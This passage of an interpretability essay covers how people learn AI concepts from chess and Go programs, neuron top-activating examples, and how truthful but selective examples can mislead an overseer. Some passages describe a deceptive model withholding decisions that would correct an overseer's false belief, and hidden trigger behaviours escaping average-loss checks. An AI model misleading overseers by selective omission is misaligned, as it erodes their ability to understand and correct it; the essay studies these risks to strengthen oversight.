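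Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the middle phase may have primed the players to look for counterintuitive moves, because the puzzles all came from positions with surprising solutions. They argue that players at this level already look for such moves routinely. I find that only partly reassuring, because the first grandmaster had just missed all 12 puzzles. A player who had done that could start rejecting their favourite move every time and picking at random between two other plausible ones. If AlphaZero's move was always one of those two, they would solve 6 of 12 puzzles on average, one more than this grandmaster solved after the middle phase.

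The new puzzles may also have been easier than the old ones. Random assignment prevents a systematic difference, but with four puzzles per concept in each phase, the two sets could easily differ in difficulty by chance. The researchers could have reduced this problem by giving some players the sets in the opposite order, but they gave each player different concepts to cover more of them.

The trial counted a solution as correct if it agreed with AlphaZero. This is the right standard for testing fidelity, and the trial is one of the few that apply it to new cases without an explanation on the screen. It is less suitable for testing whether the players got better at chess. Two strong versions of AlphaZero had disagreed about positions of this kind, so in some of them another move may have been nearly as good.

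The puzzles also didn't test whether players could tell when a concept applied, because every puzzle in a set was an example of its concept. Having a concept includes knowing when not to use it, but someone who played AlphaZero's kind of move in every position would have done very well on these puzzles.

### One concept learned, one not

One grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for one concept before the lesson and two of four after it. Schut and colleagues describe the concept as playing quiet moves that improve the placement of one's pieces, exploit the opponent's weaknesses, and prepare an unconventional sacrifice.

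In one of its puzzles, the grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural move that develops a piece and helps control the centre. AlphaZero moved the bishop two squares further, to g5. Black's best reply attacks it with a pawn, and the bishop retreats to e3, but the pawn's advance has weakened the shelter around Black's king. Several moves later, White can give up the queen, which players value at nine points, for a knight and a bishop worth six together. White stands better after this sacrifice, but would be losing if the pawn were still on its old square.

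In another puzzle, AlphaZero made a modest queen move that prepared a pawn advance in front of White's own king many moves later. The grandmaster understood the plan after seeing it, and called the queen move useful but the pawn advance "not natural".

Schut and colleagues concede that it is not immediately clear what these two puzzles have in common. They tried to explain the concept by measuring its links to known concepts, and found connections to gaining space (controlling more of the board) and recapturing pieces. So a player who learned the concept learned something its discoverers could describe only loosely, and in that situation examples should be more useful than words.

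But two out of four is very little evidence. A player who has a 25 percent chance of solving each puzzle and learns nothing will score zero on the first four and at least two on the next four about 8 percent of the time. Among 13 concepts, we should expect about one such result by luck.

The preprint also describes a concept that a grandmaster did not learn, which is to put space ahead of material (the total value of one's pieces). A strong prior belief could explain this in a Bayesian model of the learner. Players count material from their first lessons, so they may start out thinking a good plan is 100 times as likely to preserve material as to give it up for space. If each of four exemplars is twice as probable under the idea of giving up material, the odds against that idea are still about 6 to 1 after the lesson. Schut and colleagues also suspect that people and AlphaZero have different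 prior beliefs about which ideas apply in which positions. However, the concept that a grandmaster did learn required giving up a queen, so attachment to material can't fully explain the failure. With so few puzzles, the difference between the two concepts may also be due to chance.

### Later attempts to explain chess programs

Later research has done more to find and describe such concepts than to teach them. *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* (2024) extends the search for concepts behind whole lines of play to Leela Chess Zero, an open-source counterpart of AlphaZero. Using Leela makes the work easier to repeat, because DeepMind has not released AlphaZero's code or games.

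*Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (Press and Golubev, 2026) tests whether language models can put the ideas behind engine moves into words. The researchers show a model four positions that follow from the best move according to the chess program Stockfish, and four that follow from a weaker move. The model proposes a motif, a yes-or-no property that should hold in the first group but not in the second. They then check the motif on 24 new positions. Eight follow from the better move, eight follow from the weaker one, and eight are near misses that begin with the better move but lose the advantage through a later mistake. A motif's score is its lowest accuracy across the three groups.

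Claude Fable 5 averaged 3.1 percent when asked directly, and the best of the eight models averaged 17.3 percent. A typical bad motif was that White's queen is on d1 and Black's is on a5. It scored zero because it fitted every near miss as well as every example the model saw. When Fable 5 first built up a stock of motifs and tested them on 200,000 positions, its average rose to 29.6 percent, the best result of all. That is still below the roughly 35 percent that someone would average by tossing a coin for each position, because motifs that hold in good positions tend to hold in the near misses too.

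A human learner could have the same weakness. A player who studies twelve examples of AlphaZero's play may infer an idea that fits all of them but has nothing to do with why the moves are good, and puzzles without near misses would not reveal the error. Future trials with players could add near misses like these with little extra work.

Fifteen titled players also chose between the two kinds of explanation. They preferred those from the tested set 60 percent of the time, though the margin of error included an even split. Nobody tested whether the explanations taught the players anything. The score measures how well a motif tracks good positions, regardless of whether Stockfish uses that motif in its own calculations.

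### What professional Go players learned

The grandmasters studied AlphaZero's play for a short time, but professional Go players have studied superhuman programs for years. In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the former world champion Lee Sedol. In the second game, it played a move called a shoulder hit on the fifth line from the edge, though players learn to use it only on the third or fourth. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reproduces an account by David Silver of DeepMind, who was there. He says that players were so shocked they suspected the operator had made a mistake, and that the idea is now part of Go knowledge.

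In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) examined more than 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021, all from the first 60 moves of each game. They had KataGo, another superhuman program, choose its own move in each position and estimate the chance of winning after that move and after the human's. If KataGo's move gives a 52 percent chance and the human's gives 49, the human's move scores 97 out of 100.

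The quality of play changed little for 66 years and then rose sharply after 2016 and 2017, when AlphaGo won its matches and other strong programs appeared. Shin and colleagues also looked for the first move in each game that made the sequence so far different from every earlier game in the record. This move began to come sooner, although the growing number of past games should have pushed it later.

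After the arrival of superhuman programs, ordinary moves improved by about 0.6 points and novel moves by about 1.1. Novel moves had been about 0.6 points worse on average than other moves at the same stage of the game, and afterwards they were still about 0.1 points worse.

The players might simply have memorised what the programs play. Shin and colleagues ran several tests of this:

- They removed the 40 percent of human moves that matched KataGo's choice. The rest still improved.
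- They looked at moves 21 to 50, by which point 99 percent of games have become unlike any earlier one. These moves improved too.
- They looked at replies to an opponent who had just departed from KataGo's choices, where a memorised sequence would run out. These replies also improved.
- They added 600,000 moves from games that a program played against itself, as though these games had come before 2016. The rise in novelty hardly changed.

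These results show that players don't only reproduce whole openings move by move, but they may still be using shorter sequences they have memorized. Much of the early game consists of separate fights in the corners, for which players learn standard sequences called *joseki*. Silver recounts that professionals now study and play joseki invented by AlphaGo Zero, a later version of AlphaGo. Someone who has memorized such a sequence can use it in a board position that has never occurred before, at move 25, or after an opponent's mistake in another corner. A memorized move may also differ from KataGo's if the player learned it from another program, or if two moves are almost equally good.

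We therefore can't tell from the record whether the players have learned the programs' concepts or just many of their patterns. To find out, a researcher could show professionals positions where a familiar AI pattern is available but a program would reject it. A player who had only copied the pattern would play it anyway.

The cause of the improvement is also uncertain, because the data are observational and all the players lived through the same events. Lee Sedol said that AlphaGo made him realise he must study Go more, and extra study could improve play without any transfer of concepts. Still, a sudden change after six decades of little improvement is hard to explain without the programs, and the Go data cover far more people and decisions than the chess trial.

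Even if the players learned concepts, the Go record offers little support for small teaching sets. Nobody chose a dozen examples for these players, who had years to study. Once strong programs were available, they could also enter their own positions and see the reply. The chess grandmasters could not query AlphaZero to find out why it had rejected their move. Schut and colleagues suggest letting players do this by trying a move and seeing AlphaZero's reply.

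### Teaching through dialogue

A language model could go further and answer questions in words. Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, propose that a model should actively help people understand it over a conversation of several turns, keeping track of what the person knows and where they are confused, and adapting its explanations to match. They call this *agentic interpretability*, as opposed to *inspective* interpretability, in which researchers open up a passive model.

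One of their hypothetical examples extends the chess study. A language model with AlphaZero's skill talks to a player and finds that they understand sacrifices but struggle with complex positional play. The model names one of its own concepts "super_chess_37", designs puzzles to teach it near the limit of the player's ability, and answers questions. This would address two weaknesses of the grandmaster trial, where the exemplars were not adapted to the player's mistakes and the concepts had no names.

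The proposal contains no experiment, and Ross and Andreas's experiment did not settle how much a teacher gains from finding out what the student believes. Kim and colleagues also point out that such lessons are hard to evaluate because the learner's replies shape them. No two people receive the same lesson, so a researcher cannot easily change one factor and hold the rest fixed. They suggest using language models in place of people in some tests, and measuring whether people do better at a final task, such as debugging a model. These models would have the same drawback as other simulated learners.

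Kim and colleagues caution that agentic interpretability needs a cooperative model. A conversation with a deceptive model may not reveal important behaviour, so they consider inspective methods a better fit for high-stakes safety work, such as auditing a model for hidden goals. They see agentic interpretability mainly as a way for people to learn from models and keep up with them while most models remain cooperative.

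In the theory of teaching, a learner who trusts the teacher draws conclusions from what the teacher leaves out as well as from what it shows. In a dialogue, a model that knows the overseer's beliefs would also know which of its decisions would correct a false belief. It could avoid mentioning those decisions without saying anything untrue. Understanding the learner better therefore makes a dishonest teacher more dangerous, even though it also makes an honest teacher more helpful.

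For models suspected of deception, Kim and colleagues suggest "open-model surgery", in which researchers would switch off or amplify parts of the network during the conversation and ask the model to explain the resulting changes. A deceptive model would then have to keep its explanations consistent with evidence it doesn't control. This seems worthwhile, although consistency is a useful check only if the researchers can interpret the evidence without the model's help.

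### New words for a model's concepts

A name such as "super_chess_37" would be a *neologism*, a newly coined word. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* argues that people and models need such words for concepts they do not share. It offers new words as a way to refer to a concept briefly, which it treats as a separate problem from understanding the concept. People can also combine a new word with others, so a player could ask for an example of super_chess_37 that involves no sacrifice.

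Hewitt and colleagues taught the language model Gemma such words in the same research that turned up the odd synonym "lack". To train a word, they took ordinary questions, added a request such as "Give me a ___ answer" with the new word in the blank, and paired each question with two answers, one with the intended property and one without. Training adjusted the word's internal representation until the word made answers with the property more likely. Across seven simple properties, such as brevity or flattery, the new words moved Gemma's behaviour an average of 92 percent of the way to that of the training examples.

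This method teaches the model by example, and each word took 2,100 training examples. Gemma did far worse when the researchers instead put ten examples in its prompt, but Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger model, did quite well with ten.

One of their concepts comes closer to something that only a model has. They trained a new word to mean an answer to which Gemini assigns a higher probability than to a given reference answer, which no ordinary word expresses. Gemma produced such answers 67 percent of the time when the prompt used the new word, compared with 28 percent when it contained five examples. Gemma learned this word together with two others, for short answers and for answers with many numbers. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that overlap between the concepts helped, because some of the short answers were also ones to which Gemini assigned a high probability.

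Whether people can learn these concepts is still untested. The main experiments measured whether models respond to a new word, and *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering* (2025) also uses the words to control models. A person told that an answer is "Gemini-probable" has a name for the property but would still have to learn to recognise it from examples. In a simple trial, researchers could show people well-chosen pairs of answers with the more probable one marked, then ask them to pick the more probable answer in new pairs. Gemini's probabilities would determine the correct responses, so the trial would measure fidelity directly. It would also take each participant far less time than AlphaZero's puzzles did, so it could include the control group that the grandmaster trial lacked.

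## What examples of a neuron's activity show and hide

Researchers usually learn a network's internal concepts by a cruder method than AlphaZero's puzzles. They pick a *neuron*, one of the small units whose outputs make up the network's activations, and run a large collection of texts or pictures through the network. Software records how strongly the neuron responds to each input and displays the ten or twenty inputs with the strongest responses. The researchers look for something these *top-activating examples* share and take it to be the neuron's concept.

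Response strength is a poor rule for choosing examples. Suppose a neuron in a loan system responds more strongly the higher an applicant's income is. Its top-activating examples are the ten richest applicants, who probably also tend to be older and own their homes. The list doesn't show whether the neuron responds to income, age or home ownership, because it includes no poor homeowners or rich tenants. It also doesn't show how the neuron responds to ordinary incomes.

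Some lists have no obvious common theme. Anthropic (2023) gives the example of a neuron in Inception v1, an image classifier from Google, that responds to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons *polysemantic*, and many of them turned to *sparse autoencoders* as a result. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that describes the first one's activations $x$ with a much longer list of *features* $f$, few of which are active at once. In its basic form, it computes

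$$f=\mathrm{ReLU}(W_e x+b_e),\qquad \hat x=W_d f+b_d$$

and training minimises

$$\|x-\hat x\|^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The first term of the loss penalises errors in rebuilding $x$, and the second penalises feature activity, so most features stay at zero for most inputs. Researchers hope that each feature will correspond to one concept. But the features have no names, so researchers generally interpret them as they do neurons, by looking at the inputs that activate them most.

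### One neuron in four collections of text

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) found a serious problem with this procedure. BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, turns a sentence into 768 numbers, and the team treated each number as a neuron. They ran about 625,000 sentences from four collections through the model: questions from the website Quora, Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, other Wikipedia sentences, and novels.

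The sentences that most activated neuron 221 followed a different pattern in each dataset. Among the Quora questions, they were about the meaning of particular songs. Among the question-answering passages, they described historical events and began with a date, such as the day in 1940 when a British pilot rammed a German bomber. In the novels, they described someone taking an object out of a pocket, coat or briefcase. Anyone who saw only the Quora examples would have concluded that the neuron detects song titles.

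To find out how common this was, the researchers read sets of ten sentences and noted any property that at least three of them shared. Some sets were a neuron's top-activating examples. Others were the top examples for a random direction, which scores each sentence by adding up all 768 numbers with random weights. The rest were random sentences. Two annotators read each set, knowing which collection it came from but not whether its sentences were top examples or random ones.

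| Ten sentences shown | Sets | Both annotators found a pattern | Only one did | Sentences that fit a pattern, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top examples for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% | 6.8 |
| Top examples for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% | 6.9 |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% | 38% | 5.1 |

The top examples clearly had more in common than random sentences did. But the top examples for random directions, which nobody expects to stand for anything, showed patterns as often as those for neurons. The samples are small enough that the true rates could differ by as much as 20 percentage points either way, so neurons may still have a modest advantage that the test missed.

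A coherent set of examples is only weak evidence that a neuron encodes a single concept. Suppose a researcher thinks a neuron is equally likely to encode a single concept or to be no more meaningful than a random direction. Even if a neuron with a single concept always produced a coherent set, a random direction would do so 82 percent of the time. Seeing a coherent set would then raise the probability of a single concept only from 50 to 55 percent.

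On average, each neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections, but this figure is less reliable than the others. The paper refers to 25 neurons, yet 25 is also the sum of its counts for the separate collections, so these are probably 25 sets of sentences from fewer neurons. Some of the variety may also come from differences between annotators, since one found 1.6 patterns per set and another only 0.56. The team merged descriptions that meant the same thing, but two people can still notice different properties of the same ten sentences.

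Someone who reads such lists alone may see a pattern even when the sentences are random. At least one of the two annotators saw a pattern in 15 of the 29 random sets, and an individual annotator saw one about a third of the time.

### Why a random direction seems to mean something

Bolukbasi and colleagues argue that BERT places similar sentences close together, so the furthest ones in almost any direction are likely to be neighbours and to share a topic. The four collections also lie in different regions, so the same direction leads to a different topic in each. Similarly, a list of the ten most northerly homes in a country may be very coherent because they are all in one fishing village, but "north" does not mean "fishing", and in another country the ten most northerly homes may stand beside a mine.

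The second part of this explanation is well supported, because a simple classifier could accurately tell from the 768 numbers which collection a sentence came from. The evidence for the first part is less convincing. The researchers measured how closely the distances among a direction's top sentences matched the distances from those sentences to their nearest neighbours. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average score was 0.026 for sets with a pattern and 0.010 for sets without one. The difference is statistically significant, but the scores seem too low to support the conclusion that the patterns come mainly from clusters of neighbours.

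Unusual sentences also appear on many lists. One Quora question, about a Snoop Dogg lyric, was among the top ten for 56 of the 768 neurons. The 1 percent of questions furthest from the others took up 48 percent of the places on these lists. Examples that appear on so many lists reveal little about any one neuron. But outliers can't fully explain the illusion, because it remained when the researchers removed the most distant 10 percent.

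Even an untrained network can produce coherent examples. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that several popular methods, including sparse autoencoders, can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. The title refers to a neuroscience experiment in which standard software found signs of social emotion in the brain scan of a dead fish. A network with random weights still tends to give similar inputs similar activations, so a neuron's top examples can share a topic. Researchers therefore need to compare their explanations with those they get from random directions or untrained networks.

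BERT's neurons may still be meaningful. In a different analysis, Bolukbasi and colleagues sorted each collection's sentences into fifths by how strongly they activated a neuron, then counted how often each of 915 words and symbols appeared in each fifth. Within a single collection, the word's frequency rose or fell steadily across the fifths for about a quarter of neuron-word pairs, compared with 1.7 percent expected by chance. For 1.9 percent of pairs, the frequency changed steadily in all four collections. More than three quarters of these pairs changed in the same direction every time, compared with the one in eight expected if the collections had nothing in common.

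Some neurons do track the same thing everywhere, most often quotation marks or words such as "can", "is" and "was". A person reading ten sentences about songs is unlikely to mention that they contain "is". The method that found these regularities used sentences at every level of activation, and top-activating examples would have hidden them.

### Predicting how a unit will respond

A more direct way to judge a set of examples is to ask people to predict the unit's response to something new. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) did this with Inception v1 in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. Each "unit" was a group of neurons that respond to the same pattern in different parts of a picture. Participants saw nine images that strongly activated the unit and nine that activated it least. They then had to pick which of two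 new photographs strongly activated it.

The researchers also tested *feature visualisations*, synthetic images that software creates by adjusting pixels until the unit responds as strongly as possible. In principle, such an image should contain only what the unit responds to. In a first experiment with ten people, participants picked the right photograph 82 percent of the time with synthetic images and 92 percent with ordinary photographs, which the researchers had included as a baseline. Participants were also faster and more confident with photographs. Without reference images, people did little better than the 50 percent expected from guessing.

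A second experiment with 23 people compared different sets of example images. One strongly activating photograph gave 73 percent accuracy, while nine strongly and nine weakly activating photographs together gave 91 percent. With synthetic images, accuracy rose only from 64 to 72 percent. Adding more examples helped, as did including weakly activating ones, which three participants said were important to their decisions. People familiar with neural networks did no better than the others.

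People could reach 92 percent accuracy without learning the units' exact concepts, because the two test photographs came from opposite ends of the range and a rough idea was enough to tell them apart. Suppose a unit responds to dogs' eyes. Its top photographs show dogs, and the ones that activate it least probably show none. Someone who wrongly concludes that the unit detects dogs, or even furry animals, will pick the right photograph nearly every time. Borowski and colleagues designed the task to get the best performance possible and acknowledge that closer pairs might give a different result. They were often surprised that people chose correctly when the examples seemed to have nothing in common.

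Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) used a much harder comparison in a follow-up, *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* They took a photograph that strongly activated a unit and made two copies, each with one part covered by a square of an average colour, such as grey-brown. In one copy, the square was where it reduced the unit's response most, and in the other, where it reduced it least. People had to pick the copy that still activated the unit more. Someone who thought a dog-eye unit detected whole dogs might expect a square over the eyes and a square over the body to reduce its response equally.

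The main experiment had five groups of 50 crowd workers. Workers who saw no reference images were right 60 percent of the time, presumably because people can guess that a square over the main object matters more than one over the sky. Synthetic images raised this to about 67 percent, and nine top-activating photographs did about as well. Photographs that the researchers had blurred everywhere except in the patch that most affected the unit also did about as well, even though they nearly gave away the answer.

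Suppose reference images reveal the answer on some trials and make no difference on the rest. Then they revealed it on about five trials in six in the first experiment and one in six in the second. Part of the gap may come from the reference images themselves, because the second experiment included no weakly activating ones. Crowd workers are a less likely explanation, since Zimmermann and colleagues also repeated the earlier comparison online and again found photographs more helpful than synthetic images. Most of the gap is probably due to the different questions people were asked. Top-activating examples show people what kind of picture a unit responds to, but very little about which part of the picture causes the response.

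### Looking below the strongest examples

Top-activating examples also exaggerate weak connections. Suppose a neuron's response has a correlation of only 0.3 with how formal a sentence is, and both follow a bell curve. Formality then accounts for 9 percent of the variation in the response. But of the 164,000 Quora questions, the ten that activate the neuron most would produce responses about four standard deviations above average. We should expect about nine of those ten to be more formal than average, so a researcher who saw them would naturally call this a formality neuron.

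If the researcher instead drew ten questions at random from the top fifth, only about two thirds of them would be more formal than average. About half would be in a draw from the middle fifth, so the connection would look as weak as it is. Real activations don't follow a bell curve this neatly, but picking a few extreme cases from a very large collection still makes a weak connection look strong.

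Sampling weaker activations can also show that a concept is broader than it seemed. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay by Cammarata from the interpretability company Goodfire, mentions a neuron in a language model that responds to the *Titanic*. It responds more weakly to stories about other voyages and to steam engines and other technology of the period. A neuron for Donald Trump responds more weakly to people connected with him and to the red hats his supporters wear.

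Suppose the *Titanic* neuron responds strongly to 20 passages about the *Titanic*, less strongly to 180 about other shipwrecks, and faintly to 800 about sea travel. The top 20 examples would suggest that the neuron represents the *Titanic*. A random 20 of the 1,000 passages would contain about 16 on sea travel, four on other shipwrecks and probably none on the *Titanic*, which would suggest that it represents sea travel. Both samples show real responses, so the right choice depends on which responses affect the model's output.

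*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a technical companion to Cammarata's essay, tested this on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open language model from Alibaba. For each token (a word or piece of a word), the researchers set the weakest 92 percent of the activations they studied to zero. The model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text, rose by only 2.9 percent. They found that a neuron has most of its influence in roughly the top 3 percent of its range and in the bottom 3 percent, where its output is negative.

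This is a reason to focus on strong activations, but not to look only at the strongest. Over ten billion tokens, the top 3 percent of a neuron's activations would number 300 million, and the ten strongest would be a tiny, unrepresentative sample of them. A sensible lesson would spread its examples over the range that matters, show how strong each activation was, and treat the negative end as a separate concept.

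Even a random sample can miss a second, rarer role. Tigges and colleagues describe a neuron that responds to Colorado and occasionally to tornadoes. If 10 percent of a neuron's responses had a second cause, a random sample of 20 responses would include at least one of them 88 percent of the time. If 2 percent did, the sample would include one 33 percent of the time.

A lesson also needs examples that nearly activate the neuron but don't. The labels "*Titanic*", "shipwrecks" and "ships" all distinguish the neuron's top passages from random text, because random text is rarely about ships. A passage about the *Lusitania*, another liner that sank, fits "shipwrecks" and "ships" but not "*Titanic*". The chess motifs that Press and Golubev tested mostly failed on this kind of near miss.

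The same problem affects automated tests of descriptions. Tigges and colleagues had AI agents write a description of each neuron. Another language model then used the description to predict whether the neuron would respond to a passage. Its predictions were 95 percent accurate when the alternatives were random texts. Such high accuracy does not show that the description has the right level of generality. The predictions could also be less useful in practice than they seem. If the model was wrong about 5 percent of the passages that activate the neuron and 5 percent of those that don't, and the neuron responded to one passage in a hundred, only about 16 percent of the predicted responses would be real.

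Researchers can also test whether examples belong together without having to describe what they share. A judge sees four passages that activate the neuron and one that does not, and picks the odd one out. Guessing would succeed 20 percent of the time. If the fifth passage is random text, many random directions in BERT would probably pass too, because their top sentences share a topic. The test becomes informative when the fifth passage is on the same topic as the others and the judge also sees sets from random directions for comparison. Repeating the test with passages that activate the neuron less and less would show at what level they stop having anything in common.

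### Whether most neurons have one main job

Cammarata now rejects a view he helped develop, that neurons are hard to understand because networks have more concepts than neurons and must pack unrelated ones together (*superposition*). This was the usual view for several years. Each neuron has two "poles", the positive and negative sides of its range. From preliminary audits of another Qwen model, Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90 percent of poles have one main job and another 7 percent or so have two related jobs. He does not yet understand the remaining 2 to 4 percent.

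Earlier estimates were much lower. In a 2023 project that Cammarata started at OpenAI, only 1.7 percent of neurons were interpretable, even by the most generous measure. He attributes the change to better tools and improvements in how networks are built. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an article in MIT Technology Review, he also argues that the best-known polysemantic neuron, the one for cats and cars, responds to a V shape that both contain.

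If the neuron detects a V shape, the top-activating examples were accurate and their readers missed the common property. The insect species and painters in earlier experiments at least had names, but people can see a V shape without considering that the neuron might be responding to it. Changing the pictures would test this idea better than collecting more of them. If the idea is right, the neuron should respond to a V on its own, and respond less to a cat or car without one.

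Cammarata emphasises that the 90 percent figure depends on what counts as one job and on how many weak activations the researcher includes. He explains odd combinations mainly by neurons coming to respond to new things related to what they already detect during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who watched this happen can reasonably call it one job. But an overseer who had only seen words containing "iy" would not predict a response to "do it yourself", so the lesson needs to treat the neuron as having at least two parts and include an example of each.

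Other researchers have reservations about the essay. The same summary reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers it little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01 percent of how the best models work. Hilton's figure is compatible with Cammarata's estimate, because someone could know what nearly every neuron responds to without knowing how the billions of connections between neurons produce an answer.

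The experiments by Tigges and colleagues are better evidence than the audits because a wrong description would have failed these tests. In one, the researchers switched a neuron off, then replaced its strong activations with values predicted from its description. This repaired 73 percent of the damage that replacing those activations could have repaired. In another, a language model used the description to write new text, which activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a collection of ten billion tokens. A pattern that only reflected the topics in that collection, like the song titles for BERT's neuron 221, would be unlikely to lead to such text.

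BERT's "neurons" were also a different kind of unit from those in the 2026 studies. They were the 768 numbers in its final summary of a sentence, and little in the network's design makes one of these numbers more meaningful than a random mixture of them. The 2026 studies examine hidden units in the model's MLP layers. Each unit passes its input through a curved function that suppresses most negative values, so it can respond to one thing and stay nearly inactive otherwise. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that explaining a model's behaviour takes about as few of these neurons as it does sparse autoencoder features. The illusion in BERT therefore does not refute the newer claims, although its lesson about comparing several collections of text still applies.

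In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026) suggest that researchers have been studying the inputs that activate neurons when they should be studying how neurons affect the model's output. Each of these neurons adds a fixed pattern of numbers, multiplied by its activation, to the model's running calculation, which can make certain next words more likely. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, is active for questions about a password-cracking program and about the author of the fourth Gospel. These inputs seem unrelated, but in both cases the neuron promotes the word "John", which is also the first word of the program's name, John the Ripper.

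An automated description based on the inputs did not mention "John". Shone and Dunlap sampled many cases of what neurons contribute and found that neurons add two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent of cases or fewer. So a list of inputs can make a simple neuron look incoherent, and it can also make a random direction look meaningful. Showing the neuron's effect next to each input would help with the first problem. An overseer could compare the model's most likely next words with the neuron on and off, a contrastive pair that isolates what the neuron does.

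Such readings can be useful in practice. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap selected neurons by their top-activating passages, descriptions and effects, and used them to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They also helped an auditor find behaviours that researchers had hidden in models.

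If Cammarata is roughly right, researchers can start by assuming that a neuron has one main function. They then no longer have to rely on a coherent list of examples as evidence that there is a concept, which is useful because such lists are poor evidence of that. They still have to work out which of the many concepts that fit the examples is the right one. The *Titanic* passages fit "shipwrecks" just as well as before, and the dog pictures still don't show whether the eyes or the whole animal matter. The new descriptions also come from AI agents, and the judge in the prediction test was a language model, so we don't know how well people would predict a neuron's responses after reading them.

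The choice of text also remains a problem. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) responds to Goodfire by pointing out that one purpose of interpretability is to anticipate harmful behaviour in unexpected situations. An average over ordinary text provides little information about those situations. Zeroing most of the activations raised the loss by 2.9 percent on average, but zeroing an activation that matters only when a rare trigger phrase appears would barely affect that figure.

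A model also needs many neurons to process each token. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons a model has to keep for each token so that its loss rises by no more than 2.9 percent. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. An overseer who spent one minute on each of those 286,000 would need nearly two and a half working years to understand the contributions to a single token. In practice, software has to choose which neurons the overseer learns about, as well as which examples to show.

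## How true examples can mislead

Software that picks examples can report every decision accurately and still leave the overseer believing the wrong rule. Two features and four cases are enough to show this.

Suppose a loan system approves only applicants who have both a job (feature A) and savings (feature B), so its rule is "A and B". The overseer expects a simpler rule and starts with a probability of 40 percent each for "A" and "B", and 10 percent each for "A and B" and "A or B". The software shows the overseer three decisions. The system approved an applicant with both features, rejected one with neither, and rejected one with savings but no job.

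| Rule | Prior | Job and savings: approved | Neither: rejected | Savings only: rejected | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | fits | fits | fits | 0.8 |
| B | 0.4 | fits | fits | conflicts | 0 |
| A and B | 0.1 | fits | fits | fits | 0.2 |
| A or B | 0.1 | fits | fits | conflicts | 0 |

The priors of the two surviving rules add up to 0.5, so the posterior for "A" is 0.4/0.5, or 80 percent. The overseer is now fairly confident that the system approves anyone with a job. If the four kinds of applicant are equally common, that belief is wrong for a quarter of applicants.

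The three decisions did not favour "A" over the true rule, since "A" was four times as probable as the true rule both before and after the lesson. But the learner's probability for the true rule doubled, from 10 to 20 percent, so a teacher who tracked only that number would think the lesson was going well.

The error is worse when the overseer trusts the teacher. Suppose the overseer believes a helpful Bayesian teacher chose three of the four possible cases. As in the earlier examples, such a teacher shows each set with probability proportional to the learner's posterior for the target. The table gives that posterior for each case the teacher could leave out.

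| Case left out | Posterior for "A" if "A" is the target | Posterior for "A and B" if "A and B" is the target |
|---|---|---|
| Job and savings | 1 | 1 |
| Job only | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Savings only | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Neither | 1 | 1 |
| Sum | 3.6 | 2.4 |

A teacher with "A" in mind would leave out the job-only applicant with probability 0.8/3.6, or 22 percent. A teacher with "A and B" in mind would do so with probability 0.2/2.4, or 8 percent. Bayes' rule then gives

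$$P(\text{A}\mid\text{examples})=\frac{0.4\times0.222}{0.4\times0.222+0.1\times0.083}\approx0.91$$

The true rule ends with a probability of about 9 percent, slightly less than before the lesson. If the teacher and the learner each reason about the other for one more round, the probability of "A" rises to 96 percent. The overseer's reasoning is valid, because a helpful teacher with "A and B" in mind would have shown the job-only applicant 92 percent of the time. But the overseer wrongly assumes that a helpful teacher chose the examples.

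If the software had shown the job-only applicant instead of the one with neither, only "A and B" would have fitted, without any need for more examples.

### Three sources of misleading selection

A selection rule can produce this lesson even if it was not designed to mislead. Suppose the system gives 3 points for a job and 2 for savings, and approves anyone with at least 3.5. Applicants with both score 5, those with only a job score 3, those with only savings score 2, and those with neither score 0. Software that shows the three decisions furthest from the cut-off, as the clearest ones, will leave out the job-only applicant, who is half a point short. Borderline cases often distinguish between two similar rules, so a preference for clear cases tends to remove them. Showing the sentences that most activate a neuron is also a rule not designed to mislead, and it produced the illusion in BERT.

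A wrong model of the learner can also lead to the same three decisions. If the teacher has not considered that the overseer might believe "A", then "A and B" seems to be the only belief that fits the examples, and the teacher thinks the lesson is complete. In the experiment by Yang and colleagues, the simulated learner indicated that sets of examples would work when they did not help people predict the classifier's errors.

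Finally, the teacher may have its own aims. Suppose a company is selling the system to a lender that has promised loans to working people. The company would prefer the overseer to believe "A", and it can show these three decisions without falsifying anything.

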